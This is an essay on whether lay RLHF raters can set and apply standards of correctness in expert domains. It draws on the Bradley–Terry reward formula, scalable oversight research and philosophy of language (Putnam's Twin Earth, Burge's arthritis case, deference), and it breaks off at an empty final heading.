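# Can non-expert overseers specify correctness in domains they do not understand?

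## What it takes to specify correctness

Companies train chatbots and other AI systems partly by having people mark the better answers a model produces, then using those marks to adjust the model. The marks take the place of a specification, which is a statement of which outputs count as right. An engineer can write a one-line specification for a program that sorts a list, but nobody can write one for a system that answers questions about anything.

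Ordinary readers can rate a model's answers well when the questions stay within common knowledge. But models now answer questions in medicine and research mathematics, and many of the people who might rate those answers are lay raters, or non-expert overseers, who have no training in either field. A lay rater's request for "the correct answer" may not mean anything definite in a field they do not understand, and they may not be able to tell when a model has met it.

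### How ratings become a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking non-experts which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. The non-experts gave feedback on less than 1% of a system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours. Their judgement was good enough for these tasks, presumably because most people can see which of two simulated robots is moving more as intended.

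Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the version for language models. Developers start with a model that can already respond to questions. They collect people's choices between pairs of its answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Then they adjust the first model so that it produces answers to which the reward model gives high scores. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) has the standard formula for the prediction:

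$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a rater chooses $y_1$. A gap of 0 predicts an even split among raters, and a gap of 2 predicts that about 88% will choose $y_1$. Conversely, if a fraction $p$ of raters choose $y_1$, the gap that fits their choices exactly is $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

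The formula does not refer to truth, so if 80% of raters choose a wrong answer, that answer ends up about 1.39 points ahead, and the last step of training pushes the model towards it. Raters who click at random do less damage than raters who share a misconception, because an even split gives a gap of zero and no push in either direction. Hiring more raters who share the misconception only makes the measurement of the wrong gap more precise. Errors like this are called systematic errors because they recur in the same sort of case and persist when judgments are repeated. They are the first problem in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

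So the ratings act as the specification whether or not anyone intends them to. A developer may tell raters to pick the correct answer, and one rating scale that Lambert prints reserves its top mark for answers that are "correct, clear, and notably helpful". But that instruction reaches the model only through the raters' choices. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that RLHF therefore rests on the assumption that raters recognise good performance when they see it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) rejects this assumption for tasks that are hard to supervise and have no clear test of success, where "human approval does not indicate correctness".

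Sometimes a rater's approval can't indicate correctness because there is no correct answer. Lambert compares choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with answering who is president of the United States. A reader who prefers an answer naming the wrong president has missed a fact, while a reader who prefers one of the poems has not, or at least not an obvious one. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer in a comparison is often only better than the other, and both may be wrong. This hardly matters for style, but when a question has a settled answer, a preference is useful only to the extent that it tracks that answer, which the rater does not decide.

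According to Lambert, whose book is current to November 2026, AI judges now provide preference data alongside human raters, though leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. In fields such as mathematics, developers can often replace the rater with an automatic check. But somebody still has to choose the principles that an AI judge applies, and an automatic check works only if somebody got its reference answer or test right. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) says that reward models, preference data and written principles all "shift the alignment problem to the specification itself".

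### Is (0,1) compact?

Suppose a rater who knows no mathematics has to choose between two AI answers to the question of whether the open interval (0,1) is compact. This interval contains every number between 0 and 1 but neither endpoint. One answer is yes, on the grounds that the interval is only one unit long and never extends to infinity. The other is no, followed by an argument about an infinite family of smaller intervals. The rater picks yes, because they think "compact" means small, as in a compact car, and they can't follow the argument in the second answer.

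The interval (0,1) is not compact. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets are enough to cover it. (On the number line, a set is open if each of its points has a little room on both sides that also belongs to the set.) The intervals (1/2, 1), (1/3, 1), (1/4, 1) and so on together cover (0,1), since the fractions eventually drop below any number above 0. But any finite selection of them has a widest interval, (1/N, 1), which contains all the others, so the selection misses 1/N and every smaller number in (0,1).

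The same construction fails on [0,1]. The family above leaves out 0 and 1, so a cover must also include an open set around each of them. The set around 0 contains every number in [0,1] up to some small distance from 0, so if N is large enough, that set, the interval (1/N, 1) and the set around 1 together cover [0,1]. By the Heine–Borel theorem, a set of real numbers is compact exactly when it is bounded and closed, where closed means that it contains every point its members come arbitrarily close to. The interval [0,1] is both, so every open cover of it, not just this one, can be reduced to finitely many sets. The interval (0,1) is bounded but not closed, because it leaves out 0 and 1.

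The two intervals have the same length, so you can't distinguish them by how small you think a compact set must be. The everyday idea also fails as a rough guide to other intervals, since [0, 1000] is compact and (0, 0.001) is not. It is partly right, because an unbounded set is never compact, and this probably makes the wrong answer more persuasive. If four raters in five reason this way, the reward model learns to score "yes" 1.39 points higher.

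### Three jobs

"Specifying correctness" covers three distinct jobs: setting a standard that determines which answers are right, finding a judge who can apply it, and judging a given answer.

The rater in the example clearly failed to judge the answer, and they might do no better at finding a qualified judge. A cousin with an engineering degree, a confident stranger on a forum and a second chatbot may look equally qualified to someone who cannot follow what any of them says.

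Yet there is a good case that the mathematicians' standard applies to the rater's question. The question uses a mathematical word in a mathematical setting. A rater who later learned the definition would naturally think "I got that wrong", not "I was asking about something else". That reaction makes sense only if the standard applied all along. A rater who insisted "I meant small, and it is small" would have asked a different question and answered it correctly.

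Specifying a standard and applying it are separate jobs that call for different remedies. If a rater's words don't define a standard, an expert can't help, because there is nothing definite to check. If the standard is defined but the rater can't apply it, then money, time or a better procedure might help. UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. They know what they want from the code but can't check it by eye, and running the program would settle much of the question.

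Most research on human supervision takes the standard of correctness as given. UK AISI assumes that a model's outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if no rater can see it at the time. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks in human supervision, alongside others such as biased judgment and limited attention. Verifying answers presupposes that something already makes them right or wrong.

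A lay rater can also reach the right verdict by luck. Someone who always prefers the longer answer would probably have picked "no" in the compactness case. In the training data, that choice looks the same as a mathematician's, and the difference shows up only on later questions where the longer answer is wrong.

### Two kinds of deference

A lay rater can rely on people who know more in two ways. *Semantic deference* means using a word with the meaning they give it, without being able to state that meaning oneself. *Epistemic deference* means believing a claim because one of them asserts it. Cappelen and Deutsch's *Reference Without Deference* roughly describes the first as wanting to use a term to refer to whatever the experts refer to with it, and the second as being confident in what the experts say about the topic.

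We often rely on the same person for both a claim and the reference of a word in it. In *Outsourcing Concepts*, O'Madagain imagines hearing from a reliable resident of Leipzig that the linden trees there are lovely. It seems he can know this before he visits, even if he has to ask on arrival which trees are the lindens.

They can also occur separately. Suppose the rater's sister, who teaches topology, says that (0,1) is not compact, and the rater insists that it is. The rater has refused to defer to her epistemically, but the two of them disagree only if they are talking about the same property. If the rater used "compact" to mean small, they could both be right. In a similar case from O'Madagain, Ned says that narcolepsy is a disease of the nose. Listeners would take Ned to have a false belief about narcolepsy, not a true belief about some nasal complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's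 *Narrow Mental Content* connects this phenomenon with the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge.

For the opposite case, Cappelen and Deutsch point to arthritis experts who speak only Mandarin. An English patient with an interpreter would be sensible to believe what such a doctor says about the disease. But the doctor may never have heard the English word "arthritis", and it is hard to see how she could influence what it means.

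Cappelen and Deutsch think that people can share a meaning with experts without deferring to them. People who trust gurus over doctors still use "arthritis" to refer to arthritis, and so does a rebel who refuses on principle to defer to anyone. If they are right, "semantic deference" is a poor term, but the lay rater is better off, because the rater's words have the same meaning as the mathematicians' whatever the rater thinks of mathematicians.

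Semantic deference is relevant to setting the standard of correctness. A rater who has only semantic deference can ask a question that has a right answer without knowing the answer. Epistemic deference could supply the verdict. A rater who believes the right expert can click "no" without understanding open covers.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition on which an epistemic authority must actually be in a much better position than the person consulting it, and that person must correctly believe that the authority is able and prepared to help. The sister meets the first condition whatever the rater thinks of her, but the second depends partly on the rater. The paper also argues that some AI systems qualify as authorities, so the best authority on compactness available to the rater may be the model whose answers they are supposed to be checking.

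### Supervising a system that knows more

AI researchers call the practical side of this problem *scalable oversight*. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as the ability to supervise models reliably, even after the models reach and pass human-level performance. To study it before such models exist, they use a design called *sandwiching*, which they credit to Cotra (2021). Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result at the end.

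Medical advice is one example. A group of non-clinicians would try to make a language model give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The model has learned from a great deal of sound research, but also from debunked studies and uninformed social media posts, and the group would have to get advice based only on the sound research.

Sandwiching tests whether lay people can reach good verdicts, but not whether they can set the standard for a good verdict, because the experts' grades already embody one. In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with existing answers to multiple-choice questions, which set the standard even more firmly. Outside the experiment, there may be no expert to judge the verdicts. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides on this research, Bowman describes the practical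 problem as how to let people accurately supervise language models for truthfulness "in domains the humans don’t fully understand".

That wording assumes there is a truth the supervisors are asking for. Separating the jobs splits the question in two. First, when a lay rater asks for the correct answer in terms they only partly understand, what, if anything, determines which standard of correctness applies, including when the experts are wrong or there are no experts? Second, given that standard, how can the rater reach verdicts that agree with it more often than their unaided guesses would?

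## How people mean things they cannot define

The compactness rater got a mathematical question wrong only if the rater's word "compact" applied to the sets that mathematicians call compact. The rater could not have listed those sets or said what they have in common. On an old and natural view of meaning, people mean what they have in mind. The rater had smallness in mind, so on this view the rater's word applied to small things and not to those sets.

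### The view under attack

Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, traced this view to two assumptions. One is that a person knows what a term means simply by being in the right psychological state. The other is that a term's meaning determines its *extension*, the set of things the term is true of. (He warned that extensions are an idealisation, since a word like "tree" has many borderline cases.)

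Terms with different meanings can have the same extension, which is the set of things a term is true of. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension. Philosophers took it as obvious that a single meaning couldn't have two extensions. According to Putnam, nobody had ever offered an argument for this.

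The psychological states in question are ones a person could be in even if nothing else existed. Jealousy, in the ordinary sense, doesn't qualify, because you can't be jealous of someone who doesn't exist. The two assumptions then imply that when two people are in exactly the same psychological state, a word must have the same extension for both. Treating meanings as abstract objects, as the logicians Gottlob Frege and Rudolf Carnap did, doesn't avoid this conclusion, because they still thought an individual mind grasps a meaning by itself. To refute the view, Putnam needed an example of two people in the same psychological state who use the same word for different things.

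### Twin Earth

Suppose a planet called Twin Earth is almost exactly like ours, and some of its people speak English. Its lakes contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviated as XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same on both planets, but after some chemistry they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

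In 1750, neither planet had the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth had the same beliefs, feelings and interior monologue, yet Oscar's word "water" applied to H₂O and his counterpart's applied to XYZ. Their scientists would have needed about fifty more years to discover the difference.

Putnam bases his claim that the words already differed in 1750 on how people explain such words. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water". The word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that this is also what other speakers mostly call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker withdraws the explanation. Two liquids are the same if they share their important physical properties, and it may take any amount of research to find out whether they do. So people can use a sample as the standard for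 a word long before anyone can say what makes something match it.

This way of setting a standard may also fail to pick out a single underlying structure. "Jade" covers two minerals with quite different chemistry, and Putnam allowed that if the samples we call water had no underlying structure in common, their surface features would have decided what counted as water.

Twin Earth only partly resembles the rater's case. In 1750 neither planet had experts who could tell water from XYZ, and "water" meant different things on the two planets because the samples differed. Compactness has no physical sample to point to, but mathematicians have a definition of it, so the rater lacks something that other people already know.

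### Elms, beeches and other people

Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. He thought the conventional idea of an elm was just the idea of a common deciduous tree. Still, when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and if he had pointed to a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong.

To rule out the possibility that some small difference in his mind determines which tree he means by "elm", Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where people call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches". On Twin Earth he has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate, who has the same associations with the word "elm" but uses it to talk about beeches. Putnam concluded that "meanings" just "ain't in the head".

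Other people can tell the trees apart, and Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labour*. He explained it with gold. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some can tell whether a ring is really gold. A wearer may care a great deal whether the ring is gold without knowing how to test it, because they can rely on the people who do. The community as a whole has a way of recognising gold, though most of its members don't. Putnam compared words of this kind to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, and complained that philosophers had thought of words too much as tools like a hammer, which one person can use.

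Relying on experts in this sense doesn't require asking them anything. Putnam's word "elm" applied to elms whether or not he ever consulted a botanist. Semantic deference can therefore set a standard for people who have no access to anyone able to apply it.

Some words don't depend on experts for their meaning. Putnam gave "chair" as an example, and he thought that "water" began to depend on experts only with the rise of chemistry. The words used in a rating task are probably mixed in the same way. Raters who mark an answer as clear understand that word about as well as anyone, but they rely on experts when they mark a statement about compactness as correct.

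### What the ordinary speaker still has to know

Putnam also required individual speakers to know a certain amount about what a word refers to. Someone who knows only that tigers are physical objects might point to a snowball and ask, "Is that a tiger?" His word still has its standard extension, so the question has an answer, which is no. But there isn't much point in discussing tigers with him, and nobody would say he had acquired the word.

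To acquire a word such as "tiger", a speaker needs the *stereotype*, a conventional idea of what a typical member of the kind is like. For tigers this includes stripes. The stereotype needn't be true of every tiger, since an albino tiger is still a tiger, and it may not be accurate at all. How much it contains depends on the word and the culture. English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards, but they needn't be able to tell elms from beeches. For molybdenum, the stereotype might be only that it is a metal.

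The rater does have a stereotype for "compact", but it is the one for the everyday adjective. Mathematicians would probably say that the rater doesn't know what the word means. On Putnam's account, they could be right and the rater's question could still be about compactness, just as the snowball question is still about tigers. But Putnam did not think that a word keeps its standard extension no matter how strangely a speaker uses it. There must be a limit, and the rater's case raises the question of where it lies.

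### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extends the argument beyond words like "elm" and "gold", which name things whose natures scientists can investigate. His example is a speaker who has the wrong definition of a word that any dictionary defines. His argument has three steps.

The thought experiment begins with a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. This step shows that a person can have beliefs about arthritis, including a false one, while misunderstanding what arthritis is. If he had meant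 "the sort of ailment I have in my hands and thigh" by "arthritis", the doctor's remark would have given him no reason to change his mind.

Burge then imagines the same patient in a different community. His physical history, his pains, and the words he hears and says are all unchanged up to the moment he speaks to the doctor. But in this community, physicians, lexicographers and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, so the patient's earlier misuse of the word is now standard. Any difference in what he thinks must therefore come from the community's usage.

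In the last step, Burge judges that the patient in the imagined community has no beliefs about arthritis at all. No word the patient knows there means arthritis, and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief from the one he has in the actual community, and this belief may well be true. So the content of a person's thoughts can depend on how other people use words.

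The argument depends mostly on that judgment, and Burge described the step as an interpretation of the imagined case. Sawyer (2003) defends his conclusion in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* but says that the argument isn't deductive. An individualist, who thinks that what a person believes depends only on facts about that person, can interpret the case differently. She argues that the individualist must then reinterpret a great deal of what people ordinarily say and believe.

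Burge went further than Putnam. He argued, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains, that many mental states, and not only the meanings of the associated words, depend on relations to things outside the person. *Foundations of Mind*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reverses the slogan by saying that meanings are in the head, but that what they are depends partly on what is outside it. If Burge is right, a lay rater's aims depend on things outside the rater, as do the meanings of the words on the rating form. Someone who wants to reward the correct answer about compactness has a definite wish, even though they can't say what would satisfy it.

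According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view was controversial when Burge proposed it, but by the early twenty-first century few philosophers denied it. One dissenter is Briscoe, who accepts in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning* that what a speaker's word means can vary while everything physical inside the speaker stays the same. But he denies that it can vary while the speaker's understanding of the word stays the same. If he is right, a rater can't count on the community to make up for a poor understanding of a word.

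### How a word reaches its users

The elm and arthritis examples don't explain how the community's usage reaches a particular speaker. Kripke sketched an answer for proper names in *Naming and Necessity*. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name passes from person to person as if along a chain. Someone at the far end may know only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something", and may be unable to distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, but can still talk about Feynman because the chain leads back to him. Putnam extended this idea to words for natural kinds.

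Kripke thought that a chain of speakers preserves a name's reference only if each person who receives the name intends to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new use. He also doubted that children who talk about Santa Claus are referring to the historical saint from whom the name descends. He offered this as a better picture of naming and deliberately did not give a full set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

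### The conditions, applied to the rater

Taken together, these arguments suggest that a lay speaker can mean what experts mean by a word under roughly the following conditions:

1. Some members of a community use the word competently, without borrowing its meaning from anyone else.
2. The speaker got the word from that community, perhaps through many intermediaries.
3. The speaker intends to use it as the community does.

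People can borrow a word's meaning from others only if somebody is competent to use the word without borrowing. Jackman's *Individualism and Interpretation* quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson's observation that if everyone meant by "elm" what others mean by it, the word would refer to nothing.

The intention may be only a disposition to follow the community's norms and accept correction, not a conscious resolution. *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism* describes semantic deference this way. When Burge's patient learns that his beliefs about arthritis can't all be true, he keeps the ones that fit common usage, and Jackman finds the intention in this response. By contrast, a man who keeps calling stools "chairs" after people tell him this isn't standard, and who explains his usage to anyone unfamiliar with it, has no false belief about chairs, because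 he means something else by the word.

Cappelen and Deutsch deny that sharing a meaning requires any deference. They regard the requirement as a leftover from the old view that Putnam attacked. Their objection may not apply to Kripke's version, which requires only that speakers intend to keep a word's existing reference when they first learn the word. Someone could meet that condition and later refuse every correction. The dispute makes no difference for most raters, since they have no wish to reject mathematicians' corrections.

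The compactness rater seems to meet all three conditions. Mathematicians use the word "compact" competently. The rater encountered it while judging answers to a question about an open interval, asked by someone using mathematical vocabulary. If the rater would accept correction rather than protest that they only meant "small", then they were trying to use the word in the sense it had in that question. So the rater was judging answers to the mathematicians' question about open covers, and "yes" is a wrong answer to it even though the rater has never thought about open covers.

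The rater's case is more complicated than that of Burge's patient, who has only one word spelled "arthritis", because the rater already has an everyday word spelled "compact" and uses it correctly. Putnam followed the usual practice of treating different senses as different words, so we still have to ask which word the rater is using. A designer who wonders whether a drawing of (0,1) is compact enough for a page margin is using the everyday word, and the theorems of topology are irrelevant to the answer.

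The setting helps decide such cases. When Burge's patient talks to his doctor, Jackman argues, he very plausibly intends to follow medical usage. When he grumbles to his brother that cold weather makes his arthritis worse, he may mean only the pain in his knuckles and thigh. This suggests that telling lay raters that technical terms have their technical senses would be an easy precaution. It would remove some of the doubt about which question they were answering, though it wouldn't teach them any mathematics.

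Burge's thought experiment of changing the community also applies to the rater. If mathematicians had used "compact" to mean bounded, so that it applied to any set lying between two numbers, the rater's schooling, thoughts and answer could all have been the same. But "yes" would have been right, because (0,1) lies between 0 and 1. Since the rater thinks and answers the same way in both communities but is wrong in only one, the standard of correctness can't come from the rater's own idea of compactness.

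### "Whatever the experts call compact"

An individualist can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the rater has thoughts about compactness itself. Perhaps the rater's thought is about mathematicians, and means "(0,1) has whatever property they call 'compact'". That thought also has an extension, and the rater understands every part of it.

McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, worked out this reply for Burge's patient. He points out that it would be absurd to credit the patient with the belief that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh. McKinsey thinks the patient merely refers to the condition by the description "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'" and believes that he has it in his thigh. In Burge's imagined community, the same description picks out the wider class of ailments. This explains why the patient's belief seems to change with the community,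 without supposing that he has a concept he doesn't understand.

McKinsey supports his account with the example of a doctor, Arthur, who has identified arthritis in a community that has no word for it. Arthur tells his friend Oscar about his research on a painful condition of the joints, and Oscar, a hypochondriac, bets that he has that condition in his thigh. Oscar seems to have the same false belief as Burge's patient, but he can't have got it from the community's use of a word. He can refer to arthritis as the condition his friend is studying. McKinsey concludes that his account covers more cases than Burge's. The example is a good argument that such beliefs don't require a public word, but it doesn't show that people who have one are using a description.

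McKinsey also reports that Burge rejects this reading because the word "arthritis" captures the patient's own point of view. The patient thinks of the condition in his thigh as arthritis. McKinsey replies that one can equally say the patient thinks of two things, the condition in his thigh and arthritis, and takes them to be the same. This dispute seems hard to settle, because the patient would probably agree with both descriptions.

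Externalists, who hold that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker, have a better answer in Kripke's argument about names. Suppose a man learned the name "Cicero" from Smith, who was talking about the Roman orator. He later comes to think he got it from Jones, not knowing that Jones uses "Cicero" only for a German spy. When the man uses the name, he is plainly still talking about the orator, even though the description "the person Jones calls 'Cicero'" picks out the spy. The reference depends on where he actually got the name, not on where he thinks he got it. Many people can't remember where they got the name and can still use it to talk about Cicero.

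A rater could make the same mistake by taking "compact" to be a term from engineering. "What engineers call 'compact'" might refer to some property of machine parts, or to nothing, but the question about (0,1) would still be about topology. The individualist can use a safer description, such as "whatever the word means in the question I was given", which is much harder to refute. But it isn't obvious that ordinary speakers have any such description in mind.

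The reply also complicates explanations of what people do. A rheumatologist and a patient may both book an appointment because they believe they have arthritis. Burge can explain both bookings in the same way, while McKinsey needs one belief about a disease and another about doctors' vocabulary. Sawyer objects to such reinterpretations partly because they lose these generalisations. McKinsey sees no great loss, and cites the philosopher Brian Loar's argument that a doctor's and a patient's beliefs about arthritis do differ.

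Jackman takes a position between them. He accepts that experts settle what the patient means when speaking to his doctor, but holds that they do so only because the patient defers to their usage.

The individualist reply poses little problem for setting a standard, because the correct answer is "no" whether the rater is thinking about compactness or about whatever mathematicians mean by "compact". But the wording of the description matters. "What mathematicians call compact" could refer to the property they mean by the word or to the sets they apply it to, and these differ when a mathematician makes a mistake. McKinsey's version refers to what mathematicians mean, so a rater who adopts it need not accept all their verdicts.

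## How little understanding is enough

Some speakers know so little about a word that they don't mean by it what other people mean. Burge imagined a man who says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. In *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity*, Sakai says we would naturally conclude that the man means orange juice and has the wrong word for it. We wouldn't say he has a false belief about apes, though we do say Burge's patient has a false belief about arthritis. The compactness rater, who thinks "compact" means small, seems to fall somewhere between these two men.

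### From arthritis to a Latin formula

Burge's patient is the mildest case, because most of what he believes about arthritis is true. *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is* (Abath, 2020) describes him as knowing in part what arthritis is. You can know in part what something is, and one person can know it better than another, whereas you can't know in part that Martin Scorsese directed *Taxi Driver*. Abath offers this as an answer to the philosopher Kent Bach, who said he had no idea what it would be to think with a concept one incompletely understands. The answer works best for people whose beliefs are mostly true, and less well for the rater, whose only idea about compactness is a bad one.

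Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech knows less than the patient does. *Deferential Concepts* (Recanati, 2000) contrasts this with our ordinary knowledge of water. Most people can tell water from gin or olive oil and need a chemist only for strange cases such as Twin Earth, whereas a person who can't recognise elms needs help even with ordinary ones.

A speaker may know only that a technical term is technical. Recanati's example is a student who asks her teacher whether Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, and what that means. The student knows that prose can contain synecdoches, and perhaps nothing more about them. Recanati also discusses an example from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, in which a diner who knows no Czech reads a menu and decides to have "kachna", which means duck. By choosing it, the diner sets a standard for the meal with almost no idea what would meet it. If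 the waiter brings goose, the kitchen has made a mistake, and the diner may eat it without ever finding out.

In the extreme case, a person repeats a sentence, such as a Latin formula, without understanding any of it. *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (Sperber, 1997) contrasts this with Lisa, a girl whose science teacher tells her that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa had thought "Sun" was the name of one object. She guesses that suns are things like the Sun, and that her teacher means something more specific. But she can already conclude that there are many suns, while a person who doesn't know Latin can't draw such a conclusion from the formula.

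### Minimal competence

According to Buckley's *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions*, Burge holds that people need only minimal competence with a word, and a willingness to defer, to express the same concept with it as everyone else does. They defer to the whole linguistic community, so the view doesn't require experts on every word.

In a passage that Abath quotes, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke gives three conditions that are enough for us to say truly that someone believes something is red. The person must be willing to sincerely assert some sentence containing the word "red", know roughly what kind of thing the word refers to (a colour), and defer to other speakers in using it. The diner probably meets the equivalent conditions for "kachna", since he knows it is a kind of food. The orangutan man doesn't know what kind of thing an orangutan is. Even so, Sakai notes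 that Burge was unconvinced by the claim that such a man can't literally believe an orangutan is a fruit drink.

The rater knows that "compact" stands for a property that an interval can have or lack, but wrongly thinks it is a matter of size. Whether they know what kind of property it is depends on how finely we divide the kinds, and Peacocke's conditions don't specify this. He also offers the conditions only as sufficient, so a rater who doesn't meet them might still have the concept.

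The philosopher Gabriel Segal denies that even the arthritis patient has the doctor's concept. Buckley reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. "Arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" mean the same thing, so a doctor who knows this expresses one concept with both phrases.
2. The patient accepts "I have arthritis in my thigh" but rejects "I have an inflammation of the joints in my thigh".
3. A rational person who reflects doesn't accept and reject the same thought, so the two phrases express different concepts for the patient.
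4. The patient understands "inflammation of the joints" correctly, so "arthritis" must express some other concept for him.

Burge denies that synonyms are always interchangeable in reports of what people believe. Segal therefore gives a version without synonyms, about a speaker who wrongly thinks the word "coffee" stands for two things. This speaker says that all coffee of one type comes from exotic countries but denies this of the other. By the same reasoning, the speaker has two concepts where experts have one.

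The third step is the weak point. Another philosopher, Joseph Owens, accepts that no rational person knowingly believes a contradiction, but he denies that people can always find their contradictions by reflecting. Buckley adds a distinction from Burge's later work between a concept and a person's *conception* of it, which is roughly the explanation they would give if asked. The patient can rationally accept one sentence and reject the other because he has different conceptions of arthritis and of inflammation of the joints, so it doesn't follow that he has two concepts.

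This is a good reply to Segal, but it leaves open how bad a conception can be before it stops being a conception of that concept. The rater thinks of compactness as smallness. Burge's distinction lets us say either that the rater has the mathematicians' concept and a terrible conception of it, or that the rater has a good conception of the everyday concept.

Czarnecki, in *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood*, objects that Burge gives too much weight to a willingness to accept correction. Someone who believes that arthritis starts with an inflammation of the trachea might tell a friend with a sore throat to see a doctor about arthritis, which no expert would do. Czarnecki argues that if two people reason and act differently with a word, it is strange to say that they have the same concept merely because one of them would back down if challenged. Burge could reply that ordinary factual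 mistakes also change what people do. Two rheumatologists with rival theories of what causes arthritis may give opposite advice, and they still disagree about the same disease. But Czarnecki is right that a willingness to back down doesn't improve the advice a person gives.

### What deference can't explain

Philosophers who accept Burge's conclusion often say that the patient can think about arthritis because he defers to people who fully understand it. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, calls deference "a red herring".

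He points to people who seem to use a concept without deferring to anyone. Some judges apparently reasoned about expected utility before most judges had encountered economic theory, and they may not have known that anyone had a precise account of it. Someone who learned a concept at school and has since half forgotten it won't defer if they think they still understand it. In a case he takes from Burge, someone who comes to believe that sofas are religious artefacts knows what other people think about sofas and believes they are wrong. A critic could say that the judges had only a similar concept, so these examples aren't decisive.

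Greenberg's main argument is that even when people defer to others, this doesn't give them what they need to have a concept. On many theories, having a concept requires certain abilities or tendencies. To have the concept of jazz, for example, you might need a tendency to apply it to jazz and not to other music. Suppose that a listener can't recognise jazz but defers to a friend who can. Greenberg assumes a fairly strong form of deference, in which the listener changes their use of the word whenever they notice that it differs from the friend's. The listener still doesn't gain the friend's ability. The friend may be out of the room, or may hear the mistake and let it pass. The listener may not realise that a remark was a correction. And since the friend will sometimes be tired or distracted, the listener will take over some of the friend's errors. At best, the listener's use of "jazz" depends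 on the corrections they notice, rather than on whether the music is jazz.

A theorist could say that deferring is a second way of having a concept. Greenberg replies that we would then need to know what the two ways have in common, and that a theory that makes an exception for deference has little reason to refuse others. He proposes instead that having a thought that involves a concept is, at least partly, a matter of being *responsible* to that concept's standard. A person can be responsible to a standard without any tendency to meet it. Deference may be one way of becoming responsible, and Greenberg suggests that making a promise, taking part in an activity or belonging to a community may be others.

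This idea fits raters, because someone who agrees to judge answers to mathematical questions takes on a mathematical standard, whether or not they can meet it. But Greenberg only sketches the view, and it is unclear when being responsible to a standard also gives someone the concept. For example, a night guard in a chemistry laboratory may be responsible for keeping the reagents at the correct temperature without having any thoughts about what a reagent is.

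Recanati gives deference a different role, which Greenberg's jazz argument doesn't obviously undermine. In Recanati's account, concepts can work like the word "I", which follows one rule, that it refers to whoever is speaking, but refers to different people when different people say it. A *deferential concept* has a rule such as "whatever the doctor calls 'arthritis'". When a patient who knows nothing about the disease thinks "I have arthritis", this rule picks out arthritis, so the thought is about the disease rather than the doctor's vocabulary, just as "I am tired" isn't about the word "I". The patient therefore needs a link to somebody who understands the word, but doesn't need to be able to recognise the disease.

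Recanati originally compared deferential concepts to words in quotation marks. A diner may begin with "kachna" in quotation marks and end up simply thinking about duck. Woodfield objected that this makes understanding all or nothing, because learning is gradual and quotation marks can't come off gradually. Recanati agreed and revised the theory so that a public word is itself a deferential concept from the moment someone picks it up, and learning consists in connecting it to other concepts, such as the look of a particular tree. He admitted that he didn't know how to describe the way these concepts merge.

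On Recanati's account, a rater who knows only that "compact" is a mathematical term can use it to ask the same question a mathematician would. A rater who thinks it means "small" is harder to classify, because they already connect the word to the wrong concept.

### Half-understood beliefs and familiar words

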